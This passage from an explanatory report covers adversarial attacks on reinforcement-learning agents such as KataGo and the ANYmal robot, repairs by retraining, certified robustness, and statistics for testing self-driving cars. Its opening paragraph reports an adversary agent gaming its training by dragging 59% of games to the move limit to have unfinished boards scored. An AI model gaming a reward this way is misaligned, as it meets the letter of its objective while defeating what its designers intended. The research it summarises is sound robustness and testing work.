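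While learning this attack, the adversary also learned to exploit the move limit in its training games. It prolonged 59% of its games to the 900-move limit, at which point the program scored the unfinished board. The researchers cut this share to 22% by counting such games as losses, and then to zero by penalizing them more than the heaviest ordinary defeat.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to the training data. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. The training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo, but it started from an adversary that had already taken more than ten times as many GPU-days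 to train. The new adversary's win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

In each of the nine rounds, the retrained victim quickly learned to beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Every new adversary still attacked a ring, but changed its size, its location or the stones inside it. To a person these are minor variations, and anyone who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one at a time.

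Training the adversaries to find attacks also took far more computation than retraining the victims: 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, compared with 282. The researchers suggest that a way to generate varied attacks with less computation might make it possible to train against enough of them.

The separately trained adversary in the table had never played the victims from earlier rounds. It still learned to attack a ring, by leaving many of its own stones open to capture and threatening to cut the ring at a weak link. KataGo protects the link when it should capture one of the exposed stones, and loses the whole ring. This adversary and another new one, which passed for its first few moves, seldom won at 4,096 visits. But deep search does not make the repaired network safe, since the ninth-round adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

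The transformer reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move, and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Further training raised the adversary's win rate to the 78% in the table. The 467% figure is high because the transformer had little training by KataGo's standards and most of the adversary's training came before it played the transformer. The result is evidence against convolution as the cause of the weakness. Self-play, or deep learning more generally, is a likelier cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better.

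These tests don't cover KataGo's current networks. In May 2024, the developers began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because they would have had to adapt their software. According to KataGo's May 2026 release notes, training was still under way. Two more years of training on ring positions may have helped, but the 2024 results cannot show by how much.

### What would count as a robust Go program?

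A program that loses one game in a thousand to a strange opponent might be robust enough for some purposes, so Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness. The first, human robustness, compares the program with an ordinary skilled player. In this definition, an all-knowing observer can pause the game at any move and let that player choose in place of the program. The program is human-robust if the observer can never find a move where the player would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.

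The observer picks the moment so that the player doesn't have to foresee the program's mistakes, but the player gets no hindsight about what to do. The word "intentionally" rules out accidental good moves. Some beginners waste turns capturing stones that are already lost, which happens to spoil certain attacks, but they would stop as they improved. None of the defended programs is human-robust. Against a ring attack, an amateur would capture the adversary's stones inside the ring before losing the ring. People can also carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

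Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train a successful adversary. A tester can measure only an upper limit, because an attack that needs less compute may exist. If success means winning half the games, the limit is at most the compute used to train the victim, since repeating that training produces an equal opponent. An attacker who can copy the victim's weights gets an equal opponent without any training. Under a stricter standard, an 81% win rate at 512 visits, the robustness of the network from the nine rounds is at most 5% of the compute used to train it.

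For the last definition, inference-compute robustness, the researchers compare how quickly extra search lowers an adversary's win rate with how quickly it helps the program beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The nine-round network does well against the separately trained adversary, since searching eight times as much cut that adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. Against the ninth-round adversary, searching sixteen times as much cut the win rate only from 59% to 42%. Whether a network looks robust by this definition can therefore depend on the adversary.

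### Repairs that worked better

Gleave and colleagues retrained the simulated runner that fell over when its opponent lay down. They trained one version only against the adversary, and a second against either the adversary or a normal opponent, picked at random for each game. The adversary's win rate fell from almost 90% to around 10% against both versions, but the first version lost its ability to play against a normal opponent.

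New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original adversary had, so retraining did not lower the win rate. But the new adversaries won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original never touched it. Gleave and colleagues conclude that retraining protects against attacks that rely on confusing the victim. Tripping a runner is also closer to what a blocker is supposed to do, and even a good runner might sometimes fall over an obstacle. Still, the new adversaries also beat the original runner, and retraining that doesn't lower the win rate is of limited use to someone who needs the runner to stay upright.

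The best result comes from ANYmal, the four-legged robot that fell when Shi and colleagues combined misleading commands with errors of up to 3 degrees in its sensed orientation. They trained an adversary that could use commands, orientation errors and forces on the feet, then continued training the stronger controller in simulation. The robot faced this adversary in 5% of cases and random disturbances, as before, in the rest. They kept the adversary's share low because one that topples the robot easily can make it overcautious.

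They then trained new adversaries against the retrained controller. None made the robot fall, in simulation or on the real machine, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The operator also pushed the robot during the real test. The retrained robot kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress too, where the original quickly lost it. The adversary had never used either surface, so the controller seems to have learned something more general than how to resist one attack sequence.

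A second experiment had more modest results. Shi and colleagues took a simpler controller that had trained with random pushes, retrained it on an adversary's pushes, and attacked it again. A new adversary could still topple it, but needed more force than before, especially on uneven ground.

### How to train for attacks nobody has found yet

A developer who retrains a policy against one adversary at a time only responds to attacks already found. Several methods are meant to make the policy robust in advance, but each relies on assumptions about what an attacker can do.

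If the attacker can only make small changes to observations, a developer can penalise the policy for reacting to them. Training then maximises

(expected return) − κ · (average over s of the largest D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)) for any ŝ in B(s))

As in the state-adversarial model, D is the distance between action probabilities and B(s) is the set of allowed observations. κ sets the strength of the penalty. At each update, the program searches for the false observation that changes the action most, then adjusts the network to change it less. This works if nearby observations usually call for similar actions, but it doesn't teach the agent to plan for the possibility that its observations are false.

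*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must cross a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the agent should take the wide one in fog. To learn this, its training has to include the long-term consequences of misjudging its position, because steadier reactions to small errors would not make it choose the wide bridge.

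Alternating training retrains an agent on the failures an adversary finds. Zhang and colleagues (2021) freeze the agent while an adversary learns which false observations lower the agent's return. They then freeze the adversary while the agent learns to cope, and repeat. Giving the agent's network a memory made the agent more robust, as it had in their grid with traps. The method relies on the training adversary being about as good as any the agent will meet later.

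It also needs about twice as much simulation, because the agent and the adversary each need their own runs. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra runs by using the fact that one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the agent already has an estimate Q(s, a) of its return from action a in state s. The value to an adversary of showing ŝ when the true state is s is then

Q_adv(s, ŝ) = −(average of Q(s, a) over the actions that the agent would take on seeing ŝ)

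The agent's own estimate therefore shows which false observations would do the most harm, so no second network has to learn this by trial and error. The result depends on how good that estimate is, and training has to make the estimate reflect the attacks too.

Other methods let the adversary act on the world. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a second network applies forces to the agent's body or surroundings while both learn. The aim is a policy that copes with changes in mass, length or friction. A robot trained to withstand pushes may still fail when its sensor readings are false, because the pushes in training are real and its sensors report their effects correctly.

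For games, Gleave and colleagues propose a varied population of opponents. New agents keep joining the pool, and each trains for a long time against a fixed opponent, so it might find strategies that ordinary self-play never reaches. Tseng and colleagues suggest an algorithm that approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego, which has a far larger game tree than Go. It is so far only a proposed way to discover the cyclic attack and train it away. A population helps only if its members exploit different weaknesses, so training against nine adversaries that all attack rings would not prepare KataGo for the gift attack.

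### What can a developer guarantee?

A network's design can limit how strongly it reacts to errors in its inputs. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that scores every possible action and takes the highest-scoring one. The arithmetic in each layer ensures that if no input changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than ε.

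Suppose the best action scores 0.9 and the second best 0.5. An error of size ε can lower the first score and raise the second by at most ε each, so the gap of 0.4 shrinks by at most 2ε. No error smaller than 0.2 can change the action. In general, the safe radius is at least half the gap. If it exceeds the largest allowed error in every state, no attack within that limit can lower the return.

Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary network as a teacher. To get large gaps, they then train the smooth network to copy the teacher's actions while widening the gap between its own top two scores. The guarantee covers only policies that choose from a list of actions, so it suits a video game better than a robot with twelve continuous joint targets. It also doesn't ensure that the teacher's action was good, and some states may have gaps too small to protect them.

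Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, prove a guarantee against hostile opponents. They point out that ordinary alternating training may never converge, because each side can keep adapting to the other's latest strategy. In their method, the adversary finds its best reply to the current victim, then the victim takes one small step to improve against that reply, so it always learns from something close to its worst-case opponent.

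They prove that the victim's average exploitability over training comes within any chosen distance δ of the lowest possible value after a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ². Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many rounds. Finding a perfect reply in every round usually takes too much computation, so a second version lets the adversary learn much faster than the victim. This version also has a guarantee, but it requires far smaller learning steps.

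The proof assumes that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every action in every state. That is possible in Kuhn poker, a tiny card game used for research, but not in Go. The proof also requires that play starts often enough in the states that matter. Liu and colleagues tested the faster version with neural networks in simulated sumo, where the proof doesn't apply. They trained new adversaries against the finished victims. These adversaries did worse against victims trained with Liu and colleagues' method than against victims trained by self-play or with both sides learning at the same speed.

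The proof requires the adversary to find its best reply. In KataGo's nine rounds, several adversaries fell well short of that, even though the adversaries used 18 times as much computing power as the victims.

### Does robustness cost normal performance?

Retraining a policy to resist attacks may make it perform worse when it isn't attacked. After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo lost 66% of its games against its starting network, with both using 4,096 visits. The researchers had expected some loss of strength. In preliminary tests, KataGo often became much weaker when games against adversaries made up 20% or more of its training data, and it learned to resist the attack more slowly when those games made up 5% or less.

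The runner trained against both kinds of opponent also got worse at its ordinary task, and the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 47% to 57%. ANYmal's ordinary performance hardly declined. Its average error in following its commanded speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, and fell slightly on rough ground.

In December 2025, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* compared training methods on four simulated robots, with 17 agents for each method. Each cell shows the return without an attack, followed by the lowest average return under six kinds of attack on the observations.

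| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Against the strongest adversary | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Penalty for changing actions | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| Weaker adversary plus ordinary training | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

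Training against the strongest adversary cut normal returns by 32% to 72%. Attacks hardly affected the resulting ant, but it moved so poorly even without them that an ant trained with the penalty did better while under attack. A robot that barely moves has little return to lose, so robustness alone is a misleading target.

The paper argues that some policy is both optimal and robust if the allowed errors never change which action is best, but that training against the strongest adversary tends to miss it. Training improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small change helps. A strong adversary drastically lowers the return of every fragile policy, including those that lie between a poor robust policy and a good one, so training gets stuck at the poor one. In an example with two states, training got stuck this way from about a third of the starting points.

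The last row of the table uses a gentler adversary, which looks for the error that changes the agent's action probabilities most rather than the one that lowers its return most, and also mixes in ordinary training. This combination recovered most of the lost performance, and its worst results were better than those from training against the strongest adversary on all four robots. The worst results still vary a lot from run to run. For Walker2d, they averaged 2,699 with a standard deviation of 1,192. A new attack could also lower the return further than the six tested did.

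The argument does not apply when errors hide information that the agent needs, as in the three-state example in Zhang and colleagues (2020). No training method can remove the conflict in that example, so the designer has to choose between the two goals.

### Why might some repairs hold and others fail?

None of these studies tested directly why retraining worked for ANYmal and not for KataGo, so the following explanations are inferences.

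ANYmal's adversary had much less room to attack than a Go opponent has. Its few disturbances were tightly limited, so the robot stayed fairly close to normal walking until it began to fall. A Go opponent can choose from up to 361 points on every move and can steer the game into positions that no normal player would reach. Training on a sample of attacks probably covers a much larger share of the possible attacks on ANYmal than of those in Go.

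Lessons may also carry over between similar situations more easily on a robot than in Go. If a controller learns to cope with a 3-degree error in one direction, nearly the same response will usually work for 2.8 degrees. In Go, the position of a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, so two nearly identical boards may need different moves. This would fit the way KataGo learned to defend one ring and then lost the next.

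The new attackers also differed in what they could do. Those attacking ANYmal could use three kinds of disturbance, and the controller had already practised against all of them. In the experiment with one-sided pushes, the repair failed at once when Shi and colleagues gave an attacker a new option. The humanoid runner learned to ignore its opponent's strange poses, but the opponent could still physically block its path.

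The effort spent on the new attacks may matter just as much. The first cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred days of graphics-card time before suddenly finding a strategy that worked, so anyone who had stopped earlier would have concluded that KataGo was robust. An adversary that started from a copy of KataGo's own network showed no improvement in 50 million training steps, while those that started from other networks succeeded. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of retraining, the adversaries did poorly, which made the victims look safe, but the ninth-round adversary later beat those victims as well.

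By comparison, ANYmal's original adversary settled on an attack quickly, and each run tended to find only one. The failed attacks on the retrained controller are good evidence that the easy weaknesses are gone. A stronger check would be to train many new adversaries for much longer, from different starting points, and let them alter the ground-height readings as well.

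## What does it prove when a test finds no failure?

A report that a test found no failure may mean that the policy rarely fails in normal use, that one particular adversary could not make it fail, or that nothing within stated limits can make it fail. Random trials can support the first claim. A failed attack supports only the second, and the third requires a mathematical proof.

A policy can pass one kind of test and fail another. Shi and colleagues' simple walking controller never fell in 1,000 trials with standard pushes, but a trained adversary made it fall every time.

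### What clean runs show

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the upper limit on a policy's failure rate is about 0.3%, because a policy that failed more often would probably have failed at least once. But this limit applies only to the conditions the tester sampled from, so an adversary that chooses its own conditions might still make the policy fail every time.

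*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) applies this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 US road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing a rate below one per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a death, or about 474 million with one death. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles. Strictly, the count should start again whenever the developer changes the driving software.

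Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). Those miles included crashes, so the formula for clean trials does not apply to them. It does apply to serious crashes in Atlanta, where Waymo (2026) reports 5.4 million miles and estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* reports that Waymo had none. This clean record proves little, because a driver exactly as safe as the average human would have one over that distance about 30% of the time, and the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is 2.5 times the human rate.

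Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Over the same miles, Waymo had 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 86% fewer that caused an injury, and both differences were statistically significant. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Neither result directly measures the risk of death, because a car could avoid minor collisions and still have a rare, fatal fault.

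### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A tester can save most of these runs by skipping situations that the agent will almost certainly handle. But the tester has to know which situations those are, and an agent that almost never fails provides few failures to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues solved this by using records from the agent's training, when it failed more often (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018). They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, how far training had progressed, and in some cases how much random exploration the agent was doing.

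The experiments used a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The starting conditions were the shape of the track for the car and the standing pose for the humanoid. To look for a failure, the program drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

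For the median car agent, random testing needed about 1,000 runs to find a failure, while testing guided by the predictor needed five. For the median humanoid, random testing needed 110,000 runs and guided testing needed 33. Uesato and colleagues put the typical reduction at a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. Finding a fall took six minutes of computing time with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

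The humanoid had trained for about 300,000 runs. A random test of the same length would still have had more than a 5% chance of finding no falls, so a developer who ran one could wrongly conclude that the robot never falls. Another experiment compared 50 versions of the humanoid. After 500,000 runs of random testing, 36 of the versions had never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. The predictor helped to pick a version that failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing.

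A simpler shortcut is to rerun every starting condition that led to a failure during training. This often beat random testing, but one humanoid had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell from others. A developer who retests an agent only on its old failures can therefore get a clean result while other failures remain.

Using the predictor also assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in much the same situations as the final one. This can be wrong. A very early version of KataGo resisted the cyclic attack better than a far stronger later network, so a predictor trained on weak versions might not have identified rings as a weakness at all. A bad predictor mostly wastes time when the tester is searching for failures, but it can do more harm when the tester is estimating how often they happen.

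### Importance sampling

A tester who deliberately picks hard situations will see too many failures, so the raw failure rate is not the rate in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ c(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here c(x) is 1 if the run from situation x fails and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is how often x occurs in normal use, and q(x) is how often the tester chooses x.

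Suppose a robot meets a wet floor in 1% of its normal runs, falls in 1% of those, and never falls on a dry floor. Its true fall rate is one in 10,000, so 2,000 random runs would probably show no falls. If the tester makes the floor wet in half of the 2,000 runs, the robot will fall about ten times. Each fall gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated fall rate is 10 × 0.02/2,000, or one in 10,000.

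Now suppose the robot also meets a loose rug in 1% of normal runs and falls in 1% of those, so its true fall rate is two in 10,000. The tester's predictor treats rugs as harmless, and the tester puts a rug in only one of every 10,000 runs. In about 998 of every 1,000 such tests, the robot never falls on a rug and the estimate misses half the risk. In the other two, a single fall on a rug gets a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 5%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many tests is correct, but nearly every individual estimate is too low.

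Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They expect a predictor trained on weaker agents to err mostly by overestimating risk, and for the humanoid they used one that raises its estimate for unfamiliar starting conditions. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the random result if it contains several failures.

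The method needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because the estimate has to cover every important kind of failure, not just the easiest to find.

### A crash rate for self-driving software

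In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to test self-driving cars. They first build simulated traffic that behaves like real traffic, then make the other vehicles carry out dangerous manoeuvres more often and weight the results to correct for the change. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records.

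*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles for the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe, about 1,000 times the human rate, based on about 3,500 simulated trips. The test also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle was in a particular position, and the developers fixed it.

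One crash every 330 miles is frequent enough that ordinary simulation would also have found crashes quickly. The method would save far more simulation on a car as safe as a human driver, which would go about 330,000 miles between crashes.

The researchers also took a Tesla to a test track, where it passed all ten cases they tried. Even ten random trials without a failure would leave an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, and these cases were not random. The ten cases show only that the test can be run on real vehicles, which is how Liu and colleagues present them.

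### When an attack fails

As in Go, a successful attack gives only a lower limit on how exploitable a policy is. Even many failed attacks don't give an upper limit, because the attackers may have been too weak.

Repeating the attack from new random weights helps somewhat. If ten independent attempts all fail, the same formula as for clean runs gives a 95% upper limit of 26% on the next attempt's chance of success. It takes 59 failed attempts to bring this limit down to 5%. The limit covers only this method of attack, and a different method might succeed on the first try.

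A tester can also check an attack by planting a weakness for it to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SoundnessBench, a set of test problems, some of which contain planted failures that standard gradient attacks have trouble finding. It is meant to catch programs that wrongly declare a network safe, but the same idea would work for attacks on controllers. If an attack misses a planted weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist.

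A report of a failed attack should therefore include enough detail for readers to judge how hard the attacker tried:

- What the adversary could see, such as the victim's actions, outputs or activations.
- How much computing power it used, including any earlier adversary it was built from, and how this compares with the victim's training.
- How large each disturbance could be, how fast it could change, and which ones the adversary could combine, since the stronger ANYmal controller failed only under combinations.
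- How many times the tester restarted the attack, and the result of every attempt.
- Whether the tester trained a new adversary after each repair, since KataGo's repairs stopped old adversaries but not new ones.

### What a proof can cover

A program that verifies neural networks works with ranges of inputs. If one input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and another between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that computes twice the first minus the second must output between 1.2 and 1.8. The program computes such ranges for every layer. If every value in the final range is acceptable, no input in the original ranges can produce a bad output.

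The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, because the calculation only partly accounts for how neurons vary together. When the result is inconclusive, the program splits the input range into smaller parts and checks each one. It ends with a proof that the rule holds, an input that breaks it, or no answer in the time allowed.

In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning program settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it classified images, and the problems concerned small changes to individual pictures. The networks for control were far smaller:

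| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | What the program tries to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 5 | The advice follows set rules across a range of encounters |
| Safety certificates for standard control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system stays within a safe region |
| Drone moving in two dimensions | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable |

For comparison, the stronger ANYmal controller takes 341 numbers as input. Corso and colleagues explain that verification is difficult for large systems because it must cover every possible execution.

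The ACAS Xu problems concern single decisions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes such checks from those that cover a controller together with the machine it controls. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the example of a car that has to keep a safe distance for a certain time. To verify a whole run, the program needs a model of the physics and must feed the range of possible states back into the controller at every step. Any excess width in that range can compound. If each step widens the range by an extra 2%, then after ten seconds at 50 steps a second it is about 20,000 times too wide, and the proof fails even if the controller is safe.

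A safety certificate avoids this problem. The developer defines a region of safe states and proves that every state in it leads to another state in it. A system that starts in the region can then never leave, so checking a single step covers a run of any length. Such a region is hard to find, and the examples in the competition have at most six state variables.

Verification programs also contain bugs. In the competition's main track, the winning program gave one incorrect or unsupported answer, and the fourth-place program gave 94. The organisers eventually want every program to output a proof that other software can check.

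### The simulator may be wrong

More simulated runs cannot correct an error in the simulator. If floors are wet in 5% of the robot's real runs, rather than the simulated 1%, its risk of falling on them is five times the estimate, and extra runs only make the wrong figure more precise. Liu and colleagues name the simulated sensor data and the behaviour of simulated people as the main sources of error in their driving test. They gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so its crash rate excludes crashes caused by errors in detecting them with cameras and other sensors. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) warns that simulated crash scenarios can misrepresent how people behave, how vehicles move and how often each situation arises.

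A proof also applies only to the model it analyzes. The competition's drone problem replaces the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so a proof of stability may not hold for a real drone. Attacks run in a simulator can find failures that no real robot would have and miss others that it would. Real-world trials avoid these errors but cover only the conditions in which they take place. Waymo's data, for example, come only from city roads that the company had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

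### What the rules ask for

Official rules treat testing as one part of a wider safety argument. Under the European guidance AMC 25.1309, a catastrophic system failure in a large aircraft should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Showing this through flights alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, so manufacturers combine calculated failure rates for components with strict controls on how they develop software. As adopted in 2022, the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving gave an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, which would take 30 million hours without a death to show. Manufacturers can use evidence from simulation under this regulation if they demonstrate that the simulation is credible. Industry standards add further requirements. In Part I of their study, Liu and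 colleagues list ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions; ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are still unsafe; and UL 4600, which covers how to assess the whole safety argument. They argue that these standards concentrate on the vehicle's own systems and include too little about how it behaves among other road users.
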